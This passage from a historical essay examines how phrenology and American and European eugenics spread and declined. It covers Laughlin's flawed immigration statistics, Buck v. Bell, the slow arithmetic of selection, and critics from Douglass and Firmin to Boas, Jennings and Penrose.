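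Combe responded to the cerebellum measurements by calling phrenology an "estimative" science, not an exact one. By then the two sides were also arguing about what science is. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) uses this quarrel as an example of "boundary-work", in which scientists describe science in a way that excludes their rivals. Edinburgh's anatomists said that only trained people could judge claims about the brain, and Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had made up their minds in advance. He told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves, and he compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose discoveries the authorities of their day had rejected.

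The anatomists and phrenologists also disagreed about religion. Combe believed that phrenology could settle religious questions, and phrenologists traced piety to an organ of Veneration. Many scientists of the time wanted to avoid conflict with the Church and were careful to stay out of religious matters. Gieryn suggests that the anatomists treated Combe's religious ambitions as a reason to deny that he was a scientist.

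The anatomists won inside the institutions. The university chose Hamilton over Combe for its chair of Logic in 1836. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their work, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused them their own section.

Historians disagree about why the anatomists and their allies fought so hard. Steven Shapin (1975), in *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh*, explained the conflict by the social positions of the two sides. Cantor (1975), in *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, accepted much of the history but rejected the explanation. Van Wyhe attributes the conflict to personal ambition rather than class, since attacking phrenology may have helped Hamilton get his chair.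 Each could be partly right about motives, but who was right about the brain depends on anatomical evidence, such as the sinuses in the forehead, rather than on motives.

Phrenology kept spreading after the universities rejected it. The cheap edition of *The Constitution of Man* came out years after Hamilton had made his measurements, and a shopkeeper who bought it would not have been at the Royal Society to hear the case against phrenology.

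### The Eugenics Record Office

Many American eugenicists were experts themselves, so they did not have to bypass the experts to win public support. Charles Davenport had taught at Harvard and ran a genetics laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, for the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Marks calls him the most influential American geneticist of his time in *The Eugenics Page*. In 1910 he persuaded Mary Harriman, the widow of a railroad magnate, to pay for a Eugenics Record Office next door.

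Harriman supported the Eugenics Record Office until the end of 1917 and then gave it to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of $500,000, according to the office's records in the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*. John D. Rockefeller also contributed. The office cost a little over $1 million over its 29 years. Soon after its founding, it acquired a board of scientific directors, with Alexander Graham Bell as chairman.

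Davenport told an international eugenics congress in 1921 that eugenicists would command respect only if they based their conclusions on quantitative proof, because people don't have heated discussions about the multiplication table.

Davenport wanted to find Mendel's patterns of inheritance in human families, and the science he hoped to use was new and sound. In 1900 biologists had rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on peas, which showed that some traits depend on a pair of factors, now called genes, one from each parent. A recessive trait appears only in offspring that inherit two copies of the relevant gene. If both parents carry one copy, each child has a one-in-four chance of showing the trait.

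The office trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924, most of them with degrees in biology. They visited asylums, prisons and family homes, interviewed people, took medical histories and drew up pedigrees, which are family trees marked to show who had a trait. They also collected the calling cards of circus performers at Coney Island. Micklos notes in *Eugenics Research Methods* that Davenport's correspondence with an albino family led to the first Mendelian study of albinism. The method worked well in this case because albinism is easy to recognise.

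Mendelian analysis worked badly for intelligence, criminality or "shiftlessness". Micklos writes that eugenicists defined many of these traits loosely and were too quick to force their data into Mendel's patterns. A single family could hardly contradict those patterns. For example, a field worker who believed feeble-mindedness was recessive might visit a couple of normal intelligence with eight children. If both parents carried the supposed gene, two affected children would be typical, but there would be a 97% chance of anywhere from none to four. If one parent was affected as well, the theory would allow for more. The field worker also decided who counted as feeble-minded, often after a short visit or from what neighbours said about a dead grandfather.

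Pedigree charts couldn't separate heredity from upbringing. Poor parents tend to have poor children, so poverty runs through a family's chart just as albinism does.

### Laughlin in Congress

The office's superintendent, Harry Laughlin, testified by invitation before the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization in April 1920. In *Biological aspects of immigration* (Laughlin, 1920), he told the committee that a nation's character depends mainly on the hereditary qualities of its people, and he offered the reports of his trained field workers as evidence. He wanted American officials to investigate would-be immigrants in their home towns, where neighbours knew their families. He answered "Exactly" when a congressman asked whether he meant an inspection like the one "for stock and plants and seeds".

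The committee's chairman, Albert Johnson, appointed Laughlin its "expert eugenics agent", which gave him free postage for surveys of prisons and asylums and a government printer for the results. Laughlin returned in 1922 with figures for each nationality. He used a group's share of the US population in the census to calculate how many inmates it ought to have, which he called its quota, and then expressed the actual number as a percentage of that quota. For crime, *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot* put Great Britain at 37.97%, Canada at 65.49% and north-western Europe as a whole at 83.55%, and reported high figures for southern Europe.

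Two decimal places made the figures look exact, but the method could show differences between groups where none existed. In a hypothetical population of a million, 100,000 are immigrants. Nine in ten immigrants are adults, since people mostly migrate to work, but only half of the native-born are. One in every thousand adults in both groups is in prison, and no children are.

| Group | Population | Adults | Prisoners | Laughlin's quota | Percentage of quota |
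|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 900,000 | 450,000 | 450 | 486 | 93% |
| Immigrants | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90 | 54 | 167% |

Immigrant adults in this example commit crimes at the same rate as native-born adults, yet they seem to fill nearly twice their quota. The same problem affects comparisons between immigrant groups. Recent arrivals from southern Europe included many young men, who commit a large share of crime everywhere, while immigrants from Britain had often come earlier and were older.

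Johnson, a newspaper publisher and committed opponent of immigration, told the committee that he had examined Laughlin's data and found them "biologically and statistically thorough". Laughlin was secretary of the Eugenics Research Association, which soon made Johnson its president. The biologist Herbert Jennings reanalysed the figures and disputed Laughlin's conclusions, but the committee preferred Laughlin, its own expert.

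Laughlin testified again in March 1924. The Immigration Act that Congress passed that year limited each nationality to 2% of the number living in the United States in 1890, and it shut out Asian immigrants completely. Most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived after 1890, so using that year's census greatly reduced how many more could come. Italy's yearly quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000. Lombardo reports in *Eugenics Laws Restricting Immigration* that the share for southern and eastern Europe as a whole fell from 45% to 15%.

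Eugenicists were only partly responsible for the immigration quotas. Immigration had grown from under 150,000 a year in the late 1870s to more than 1.25 million in 1907, and many workers feared for their wages. Congress had already excluded Chinese labourers in 1882, a year before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Congress would probably have restricted immigration without Laughlin, but he gave its members a respectable reason for preferring some Europeans to others. The quota system lasted until 1965.

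### The model law and Carrie Buck

Laughlin's other project was sterilisation. Indiana had passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and twelve states had one by 1914, but courts struck down several of these laws. Laughlin published a model law in 1914 and a fuller version in 1922, hoping that it would survive in court and that officials would use it often. It covered the "socially inadequate", a term he stretched to include blind and deaf people, orphans, tramps and paupers, if they depended wholly or partly on public money.

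Virginia passed a sterilisation law based on eugenics in 1924. The legal historian Paul Lombardo explains in *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* that the state wanted to cut the cost of its crowded institutions and to protect doctors who performed the operation from malpractice suits. By then doctors had sterilised about 3,000 Americans against their will, some 2,500 of them in California.

Officials at the Virginia Colony for the Epileptic and the Feebleminded decided to test the law in court. They chose Carrie Buck, a seventeen-year-old who had an illegitimate baby and whose mother, Emma, already lived at the colony. The superintendent, Albert Priddy, told the court that the Bucks came from a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of Southern whites. Laughlin, who never met Carrie, supported him in a written statement. The Eugenics Record Office also sent a sociologist, Arthur Estabrook. He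 and a Red Cross nurse examined Carrie's baby, Vivian, not yet a year old, and concluded that she was "below average" and "not quite normal". The judge ruled that the colony could sterilise Carrie.

In May 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilization law in Buck v. Bell, by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the majority opinion that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

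According to Lombardo, historians later found that a relative of Carrie's foster parents had raped her, so the baby was no evidence of promiscuity. They also found that Vivian earned mostly Bs at school and made the honour roll, and that Carrie's own lawyer had conspired with the colony's lawyer to make sure the law survived. The Supreme Court relied on the facts established at the trial, which nobody there had seriously challenged.

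Other states soon followed Virginia. EBSCO counts 24 states with sterilisation laws by the end of the 1920s, and American Heritage counts 28 by 1932. Men made up about 53% of the people sterilised up to the end of 1927, but the writer Adam Cohen reports that women made up 67% of those sterilised in institutions over the next five years. Many institutions admitted women just to sterilise them and then sent them home, which was cheaper than keeping them.

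Thirty-three states passed sterilisation laws, and doctors used them to sterilise more than 60,000 people, about 8,300 of them in Virginia. Sterilisations in institutions continued into the mid-1970s. The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilising repeat offenders in 1942, but it has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Nazi Germany also borrowed from Laughlin's model for its 1933 law, under which it sterilised more than 350,000 people.

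### Classrooms, pulpits and state fairs

Many Americans first learned about eugenics at school. In *Eugenics Popularization*, Selden examined high-school science textbooks published between 1914 and 1948 and found that most presented eugenics as legitimate science. Colleges offered 376 courses covering the subject by 1928, with about 20,000 students. Columbia, Cornell and Brown were among the universities that taught it. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's eugenics era* (2016) concludes that Harvard was more central to the movement than any other university.

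The American Eugenics Society, founded after a congress in 1921, looked for audiences outside education. At an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1926, it used flashing lights and warned that "some Americans are born to be a burden on the rest". It also ran competitions for the best sermon on eugenics.

Eugenics took its most popular idea from farming. Fairs already gave prizes for pigs and pumpkins, and in 1911 the Iowa State Fair held a contest for healthy babies that organisers in 40 states copied. The eugenicist Charles Davenport sent postcards to the contest's founders, encouraging them to judge heredity as well. The first Fitter Families contest took place at the Kansas State Free Fair in 1920. Each family filled in a record of its traits, doctors examined everyone physically and psychologically, and each person received a letter grade. The family with the best average won a silver trophy.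 According to the Eugenics Archive's *Fitter Family Contests*, everyone with a B+ or better got a bronze medal with the words "Yea, I have a goodly heritage", and the winners were invariably white and of northern or western European descent.

The family of Kenneth MacArthur, a Massachusetts pastor, won a eugenics contest for families at the Eastern States Exposition in 1925. The Christian Century notes that he also wrote a prize-winning sermon on eugenics and was a spokesman for the American Eugenics Society, which supported the family contests and gave the sermon prizes.

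This evidence shows how many people came across eugenics, but not how many believed in it. Some students may have forgotten what they read, and some farmers may have entered their families at the fair for the free medical examination. Lombardo finds that sterilisation didn't win widespread approval until the late 1920s, after more than a decade of this publicity. But a legislator of that period who had learned in class that eugenics was established science would have had little reason to doubt Laughlin.

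### Conditions that helped

Eugenics attracted people who agreed about little else. Allen's *Social Origins of Eugenics* connects it with the progressive movement, whose members wanted trained experts to plan society and thought that charity had failed to cure poverty. But the rich backers of eugenics disliked radicals and trade unions, and welcomed the claim that labour unrest came from the defective heredity of immigrants and had nothing to do with wages. Yuill's *America must remain American* describes how liberals contributed to the racial restrictions in the 1924 Immigration Act. Eugenics also attracted MacArthur, who believed in the Social Gospel, a Protestant movement to apply Christianity to poverty and injustice.

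Leading geneticists who supported eugenics were just as divided in their politics. Ronald Fisher, the statistician whose theorem e/acc's founders cite, was a conservative and a lifelong eugenicist. Hermann Muller, who later won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, was a socialist who wanted eugenics to be introduced after capitalism ended.

The spread of phrenology and eugenics owed more to a set of conditions that the two doctrines shared.

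| Condition | Phrenology | Eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| A respected new science to borrow from | Brain anatomy, which Spurzheim demonstrated by dissection | Mendel's laws of inheritance |
| Numbers and instruments | Calipers, and plaster heads with numbered zones | Pedigree charts, and crime figures to two decimal places |
| Patrons | Henderson's bequest | Harriman and the Carnegie Institution |
| Usefulness to administrators | Deciding which prisoners could improve | Reducing the cost of asylums and justifying quotas |
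| Flattery of the audience | Middle-class readers learned that they could perfect themselves and guide the poor | Families won medals for their ancestry |
| Weak checks | Combe told listeners to judge for themselves | Supporters vouched for one another |

Most of these conditions can help a sound theory just as much. Victorian campaigners for clean water also had new science, impressive statistics, rich supporters and grateful officials, and they were right. The wealthy patrons of eugenics were therefore very little evidence for or against it. Phrenology and eugenics also borrowed science that was partly correct. Different parts of the brain do have different functions, and physiologists kept some of Gall's ideas after rejecting phrenology.

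Weak checks on eugenic research let errors survive. Laughlin drafted the model for Virginia's law and then gave evidence under it against a woman he had never met. The second expert came from his own office. Johnson appointed Laughlin, approved his statistics and later presided over the association Laughlin served as secretary. The office's journal, *Eugenical News*, published the movement's research. These people probably believed what they said, but a mistake in a field worker's notes could end up in a pedigree and then in a congressional hearing without being seen by anyone who had a reason to look for it.

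Phrenology had a determined critic in Hamilton, whose tests were good for their time. But Combe's audience could feel the bumps on their own heads and had no way to measure a sinus, so the tests had little effect on them.

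## What brought the older doctrines down

The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office at the end of 1939, after its own advisers had told it that the research was poor. Yet in the early 1970s doctors in North Carolina were still sterilising people on the orders of a state Eugenics Board. Scientists stopped supporting eugenics long before the laws ended, so the two changes need separate explanations. Critics had raised some of the best objections to ranking people before either change, but those objections had hardly any effect at first.

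### Douglass and Firmin

In July 1854 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery sixteen years earlier, addressed the student societies of Western Reserve College in Ohio at their graduation. No major American university had ever had a black keynote speaker at a graduation, and the college's president and faculty tried to get the students to withdraw the invitation. Nearly 3,000 people came. In his address, *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, Douglass argued against Samuel Morton and his followers, who held that the human races had separate origins.

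Douglass attacked the comparisons between races but did not dispute the skull measurements. Books on race showed a European with a noble brow beside an African with distorted features, and writers contrasted uneducated black people with statesmen like Daniel Webster, whom hardly any white man could match either. Morton had described the ancient Egyptians as brown-skinned, with rounded noses, rather thick lips and curly black hair, but insisted that they were unrelated to black Africans. Douglass remarked that a man who looked like that in America would have no difficulty passing for black. He also said that "the very crimes of slavery become slavery's best defence", because slavery kept people ignorant and slaveholders then cited their ignorance as a reason to keep them enslaved.

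Some of his own science was poor. He thought that children inherit their intellect from their mothers, and he relied heavily on the Bible. But towards the end he argued that even if he was wrong about origins, it would not matter, because human rights have the same basis for every variety of human being. Huxley and Moore later separated facts from values in a similar way in their replies to evolutionary ethics.

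Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer and diplomat, challenged the measurements used to rank races. While serving in Paris in the 1880s, he joined the Anthropological Society that Paul Broca had founded, whose members divided humanity into superior and inferior races. He wanted to propose a debate but expected them to refuse, so he wrote *De l'égalité des races humaines* (1885). According to Theories of Race's *Anténor Firmin*, he finished its 660 pages in eighteen months. In it, he showed that the anthropologists' tables of heads, faces, noses and eye sockets contradicted one another. On Broca's index of the face, for example, an African group that Broca considered among the most primitive came out close to Parisians. Measurements of a real racial hierarchy should have ranked the races in roughly the same order each time.

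Fluehr-Lobban, in *Anténor Firmin and Haiti's contribution to anthropology*, found that Firmin gave the society a signed copy of his book and that its journal never reviewed it. The society's records show that he spoke only twice. On one occasion Clémence Royer, who had translated Darwin into French, asked him whether he owed his intelligence to a white ancestor. Douglass had complained of the same assumption thirty years before. This assumption protects a racial ranking from any counterexample, because the ranking's defenders can credit every able black person's ability to white ancestry.

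Haitian scholars and Pan-Africanists remembered the book, but an English translation appeared only in 2000.

Douglass and Firmin were ignored for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. Newspapers praised Douglass's speech, but slaveholders had a great deal of money at stake, and it took a war to free the people they owned. The Paris anthropologists decided what their journal discussed and lost nothing by not answering Firmin. Similarly, insurers went on using race after Kelly Miller refuted Hoffman in 1897. Firmin expected things to change in the twentieth century, when scientists of every colour could use the instruments and check the results.

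### The arithmetic of selection

Eugenicists found it harder to ignore an objection from genetics. In 1912 Charles Davenport predicted that if institutions kept "defectives" from having children for one generation, there would be practically none in the next. Like most geneticists of the time, he believed that feeble-mindedness was recessive, meaning it took two copies of the gene to cause it. But in that case most copies of the gene would be in people who have only one and seem normal.

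Call the recessive form's share of all copies of the gene q. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child gets two recessive copies with probability q². When q is 0.1, that is 1 person in 100, and another 18 in 100 carry one copy. If the affected person has no children, the next generation comes from the other 99, who have 198 copies of the gene between them. Eighteen of these are recessive, so q falls from 1/10 to 1/11. The next generation brings it to 1/12. In general, if the share starts at q₀, then after n generations it is

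qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n·q₀)

| Generations | q | People affected | Fall from the start | Carriers for each affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | 1 in 100 | – | 18 |
| 1 | 1/11 | 1 in 121 | 17.4% | 20 |
| 3 | 1/13 | 1 in 169 | 40.8% | 24 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 1 in 400 | 75% | 38 |
| 90 | 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 198 |

Selection takes 90 generations, or more than two thousand years, to reduce a recessive trait from 1 in 100 people to 1 in 10,000. It slows down as the trait becomes rarer because a larger share of the copies of the gene is hidden in carriers. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published figures like these in 1917, and opponents of sterilisation soon quoted them.

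Ronald Fisher answered in 1924 using Punnett's own assumptions, but pointed to the second row of the table instead of the last. He argued that a cut of 17.4% in one generation, and of more than 40% in three, would save a lot of money and misery, and that no eugenicist needed to eliminate the last case. He added that affected people often marry each other, which would make selection faster. His argument is sound, but only for common traits. If a condition starts at 1 in 10,000, the first generation of selection reduces it by just 2%.

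*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces what happened to the 17.4% figure. Britain's Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article in its campaign to legalise voluntary sterilisation. The society's president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for another pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to impress doctors, but they were not persuaded. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who had worked with such patients for years, said that only about one in twenty of them had a parent with the same diagnosis, so sterilising the parents could prevent at most 5% of cases.

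Tredgold's figure was a problem for the whole theory. If a single recessive gene caused the condition in 1% of people, and those people had as many children as anyone else, about 19% of patients should have had an affected parent. Either the genetics was wrong or affected people were already having few children. In either case, sterilisation would achieve less than Fisher had calculated. Within a few months the Eugenics Society dropped the number from its pamphlets, but it kept campaigning for the law.

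Most eugenicists reacted in this way. Diane Paul, a historian, and Hamish Spencer, a biologist, asked in a 1998 essay whether eugenics had rested on an elementary mistake, and found that many geneticists knew the arithmetic and remained eugenicists. Edward East, who first drew attention to the problem, was a eugenicist, and so was Punnett. Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, adds that Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain the arithmetic to the public, still thought that "every case saved is a gain". Eugenicists stopped promising results in a generation or two, but Germany, Japan and several Scandinavian countries passed new sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940, long after eugenicists had understood the problem.

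### Boas and the immigrants' heads

Franz Boas, a German-born Jewish anthropologist at Columbia University, questioned whether the supposed marks of race were fixed. From 1908 he studied immigrants in New York for a congressional commission. He and his assistants measured nearly 18,000 people, among them Jews from eastern Europe, Bohemians, Sicilians and Neapolitans. They recorded the cephalic index, the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length. Many anthropologists regarded it as one of the most stable racial traits.

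Boas compared children born in Europe with children of the same nationality, and often of the same parents, born after the family had reached America. The American-born Jewish children had slightly longer heads, and the American-born Sicilian children had slightly rounder ones. Since both groups had the same ancestry, Boas concluded that something in their surroundings had caused the difference.

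Two teams reanalysed Boas's data almost a century later. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz reported in 2002 that the effect of birthplace was tiny compared with the differences between ethnic groups. Clarence Gravlee, Russell Bernard and William Leonard replied in 2003 that the effect was real and that Boas had been largely right. The teams disagree less than they appear to, because they asked different questions. Ancestry affects head shape more than birthplace does, but head shape did change within one generation, which was all Boas needed to show.

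The commission published his findings in 1911 and recommended restricting immigration anyway.

### Laughlin's critics

Congress also paid little attention to the people who checked Harry Laughlin's statistics. Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins, disputed Laughlin's claim that southern and eastern Europeans were genetically inferior in written testimony to the immigration committee. He found that Laughlin's own tables did not support the proposed quotas, since the Irish, whom the quotas favoured, had one of the worst records for insanity. He also argued that the same genes can produce very different results in different conditions.

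*Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes a fuller check by Joseph Gilman, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, in 1924, the year Congress passed the quotas. Laughlin had counted prisoners in 1921 but taken each nationality's share of the population from the 1910 census, so any group that had grown quickly in between looked more criminal than it was. Laughlin said this allowed for the time between an immigrant's arrival and a possible arrest. He had no such excuse for ignoring sex. State and federal prisons held twelve times as many men as women, and men often emigrated before their families. More prisons had also replied from the north-east, where immigrants were concentrated, than from the rest of the country.

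In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association, led by Abraham Myerson, reviewed the evidence for sterilisation. It found no good reason to think that mental illness was increasing or that one inherited trait lay behind the different psychoses. It judged much of the existing research "entirely invalid", and named Davenport and his colleagues. It opposed compulsory sterilisation laws but would have allowed voluntary sterilisation for a few conditions whose inheritance was well understood, such as Huntington's disease. The states largely kept their sterilisation laws after the report.

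Critics had more success with the research's funders. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution's president, John Merriam, asked Thomas Hunt Morgan and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him it was mostly second- or third-rate. He sent a committee to inspect the Eugenics Record Office in 1930 and another a few years later. The second committee complained that hardly anyone used the records and that the staff were putting enormous effort into a "futile system for indexing".

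The records make the complaint understandable. One field worker relied on the memories of old neighbours to describe a man who had been dead for almost fifty years as "a peculiar, silly old fellow who drank a good deal", and entered him in a pedigree. In a 1919 study, Davenport himself had attributed the love of the sea he found in naval officers' families to a recessive gene.

By the time of the final decision, Davenport had retired and Laughlin was ill, which made the office easier to close. Even so, the reviews probably mattered. David Heron, a statistician in London, had exposed the same faults in 1913, but he had no control over the office's budget. Heron was also a eugenicist, and worried that careless work would discredit the cause.

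Allen finds that criticism almost never changed the minds of the movement's leaders. The exceptions were two psychologists. Carl Brigham retracted his racial ranking in 1930, and by then Henry Goddard had withdrawn much of what he had said about feeble-mindedness.

### Why Britain passed no sterilisation law

Britain, Francis Galton's own country, never passed a sterilisation law, although its politicians had the same genetic evidence as politicians elsewhere. The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* noted in 1931 that sterilising anyone for non-medical reasons was illegal, even at the patient's request. Surgeons at public hospitals would not take the risk, so British eugenicists needed Parliament to change the law.

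In July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a sterilisation bill. It covered only "mental defectives", and required their consent or that of a relative or guardian. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Church admitted that the idea might be "in advance of public opinion". He also called the bill a first step towards a compulsory law, which probably hurt its chances. Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and fellow Labour MP, called it pagan and anti-democratic. The House refused permission by 167 votes to 89, and 130 of the 167 were Labour members.

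Opponents doubted that people whom doctors had certified as mentally deficient could give real consent. They also saw the bill as an attack on the working class, whose children were most likely to end up in institutions. The Eugenics Society responded by changing its tactics. Its secretary, Carlos Blacker, had already arranged an operation for a working man with deformed hands and feet, who had written to the society for help. Blacker drafted a letter for him to send to the newspapers, presenting sterilisation as a privilege of the rich that the poor should have too. In 1934 a government committee unanimously recommended a voluntary law. Hansard (1934) records a motion asking ministers to act on the recommendation, but they never did.

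Catholics were another obstacle. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930, and many Labour MPs depended on Catholic voters. *The Catholic fight against Eugenics in Britain* (Sutherland, 2024) presents the Church as the defender of the poor against compulsory sterilisation. Sutherland is the grandson of a doctor who led that fight, so he has some interest in crediting it. Catholics were a small minority in Britain and could hardly have defeated the bill without the rest of the Labour party.

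Comparing Britain with other countries makes the causes a little clearer.

| Country | Sterilisation law | People sterilised | Position of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | A few, privately | Strong in the one parliament that mattered |
| United States | 33 states, from 1907 | More than 60,000 | Strong in some states, weak in others |
| Sweden | 1934, widened in 1941 | About 63,000 by 1975 | Few Catholics, and a labour movement in favour |
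| Germany | 1933 | More than 350,000 | No free parliament or press |

In America, opponents of sterilisation had to win the argument state by state. Catholics helped defeat repeated bills in Louisiana, but California also had many Catholics and sterilised more people than any other state. *Buck v. Bell* removed most of the protection the courts had given.

Sweden shows that labour parties did not oppose sterilisation on principle. Its Social Democrats were building a welfare state, and many of them thought a state that paid for children should have a say in who became a parent. Sweden's 1934 law let doctors sterilise people without their consent if they were judged incapable of giving it. Relative to population, Sweden sterilised about twenty times as many people as the United States, although many of the Swedish patients wanted the operation.

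Hitler's cabinet approved the German sterilisation law on 14 July 1933, the same day it made the Nazi party the only legal party. The Catholic Centre Party had dissolved itself nine days earlier. Catholic bishops objected to sterilisation, but they no longer had a party that could vote against the law.

Paul warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because there are few countries to compare and they copied each other. Chance also played a part, as when the Canadian province of Manitoba rejected a sterilisation clause by a single vote in 1933. But the scientific objections were equally available to all these governments, so they can't explain why the governments acted differently. Differences in opponents' power to block a law explain more.

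### Why scientists changed their minds

Historians disagree about how much the science mattered even to scientists. In a 1973 article, the historian William Provine traced geneticists' views on "race crossing", meaning people of different races having children together. Before about 1930, many geneticists called it harmful. Over the next decade they grew cautious, and after the Second World War they said it was harmless. Provine found almost no new human data to explain the change, which he attributed mainly to revulsion at the Nazis.

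However, new criticism did appear in 1938, when the anthropologist Wilson Wallis pointed out that Davenport and Morris Steggerda had used the wrong statistic in their 1929 study of Jamaica. They had claimed that people of mixed descent varied more in their physical traits than either black or white people, and took this as a sign of disharmony. But larger measurements vary by larger amounts, so a fair comparison divides the variation by the average. When Wallis did this, the people of mixed descent varied less in nearly every trait. Geneticists could give up a claim that had never had good evidence without new data, but they needed new data to say that race crossing was harmless, so Provine's criticism is stronger on that point.

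Elazar Barkan gave a different explanation in *The Retreat of Scientific Racism* (1992). He argued that scientists in Britain and America had begun to turn against racial doctrines in the 1920s and 1930s, before the worst Nazi crimes, because more of them were Jews, women or people on the political left. These scientists had reasons to question what their predecessors took for granted. Boas fits this description, and Firmin had predicted roughly this change.

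*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks on eugenics by left-wing British biologists such as J. B. S. Haldane and Lancelot Hogben. Hogben said that organised eugenics had become a home for "ancestor worship, anti-Semitism, colour prejudice, anti-feminism, snobbery". His friend Lionel Penrose, a fellow Quaker and a psychiatrist, studied 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester and showed in 1938 that mental deficiency had many causes. Penrose's politics may explain why he did the study, but a conservative who examined the same patients with the same care would also have had to give up the idea that a single recessive gene caused mental deficiency.

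Left-wing scientists did not always speak up. In 1934 a rabbit breeder named E. C. Richardson proposed letting Britain's Genetical Society comment publicly on heredity, because a Nazi official had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood". Haldane, the society's president, had denounced the Nazis himself but feared splitting the society, and its members defeated the proposal by ten votes to five.

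Other historians give the Nazi crimes more weight. Peter Weingart argues that eugenics lost its legitimacy after the war because of moral condemnation and a new emphasis on individual rights, not because good science had replaced bad. But Nils Roll-Hansen thinks that growing knowledge of human heredity did much to undermine it, and that such knowledge can take decades to affect practice. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Barkan describes scientists between the wars and Weingart describes public legitimacy after 1945.

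### The UNESCO statements

After the war, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, asked experts for a statement on race. The first panel consisted mostly of social scientists, and Ashley Montagu, an anthropologist who had studied under Boas at Columbia, did most of the drafting. Their statement, issued in July 1950, said that race was more a social myth than a biological fact and that all human groups have much the same mental capacities. It even claimed that biology supported universal brotherhood, because humans are born with a drive to cooperate.

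Geneticists and physical anthropologists protested that this went beyond the evidence, so UNESCO called a second panel, made up mainly of scientists from those fields. Its 1951 statement said that existing knowledge gave no basis for believing that groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development, but it didn't rule out such differences.

Fisher objected to the new version too. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, he replied that science gave "a firm basis for believing" that such differences exist, because the groups differ in a large number of genes. This doesn't follow, because groups can differ in many genes without differing in the genes that affect the mind, or in those genes' combined effect. The Nazi crimes had not changed his view of eugenics either. Bodmer and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, stress that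 he wanted sterilisation in Britain to be strictly voluntary. But in 1948 he wrote a reference for a German geneticist who had worked under the Nazis, and said that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock".

Both statements declared that equality is an ethical principle that does not depend on people having equal abilities. Douglass had argued much the same in 1854, and the UN General Assembly took a similar position in Resolution 1514 when it rejected tests of readiness for independence. If later research had found a difference between groups, it would have contradicted the first statement's account of the science but would not have contradicted either statement's case for equality.

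### Sterilisation after the war

Eugenic sterilisation continued for decades after 1945, so horror at the Nazis was not enough to end it. American sterilisations fell during the war, but the historian Philip Reilly puts this down largely to a shortage of surgeons. North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 people under its eugenics laws between 1929 and 1974, most of them after 1945. By the 1960s, most of the people it sterilised each year were Black women. Japan passed a new Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, used it to sterilise about 16,500 people without their consent, and repealed the eugenic parts only in 1996.

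Some eminent scientists also defended eugenics again. Paul lists Francis Crick, Linus Pauling and Hermann Muller among those who argued in the 1950s and 1960s that society needed some control over who had children. They feared that modern medicine was keeping harmful genes in circulation and that nuclear tests were adding new ones. In 1952 the German geneticist Hans Nachtsheim tried to revive the Nazi sterilisation law.

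Many officials supported the laws for practical reasons and didn't care whether feeble-mindedness was hereditary. They thought that people in institutions were expensive to keep and would make bad parents. A discovery in genetics gave them no reason to think otherwise, so the laws could outlast the theory that had justified them.

In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed a form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. The family sued, and the case led to federal rules that required informed consent and banned federal money for sterilising minors. By then the civil rights and women's movements had persuaded many people that the state should not decide who has children, and scandals over medical experiments had weakened trust in doctors.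 Paul thinks these movements did more to discredit eugenics than genetics did.

### What each kind of opposition achieved

The delays between objections and results are a rough guide to what worked.

| Objection | Made by | What it was aimed at | When that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field records are unreliable | Heron, 1913 | The Eugenics Record Office | 1939 |
| Selection is slow | Punnett's figures, 1917 | Eugenic sterilisation | 1970s in the United States and Sweden |
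| Laughlin's figures are wrong | Jennings and Gilman, 1924 | National immigration quotas | 1965 |
| Patients can't freely consent | British MPs, 1931 | The Sterilisation Bill | The same day |

Scientific criticism worked best on people who had asked for it, such as the Carnegie Institution's president. It changed a few minds and forced eugenicists to drop their most extravagant promises. It also gave campaigners useful material, as Punnett's figures did in Britain. It does not seem to have ended any sterilisation law on its own.

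Organised opposition has the best record of influencing policy. The comparison in the table is a little unfair, since stopping a bill is much easier than repealing a law that institutions already rely on. But the Relfs' lawsuit helped to change an established practice within a few years. Such opposition can succeed without being right about genetics, so the same political methods could also defeat a good law.

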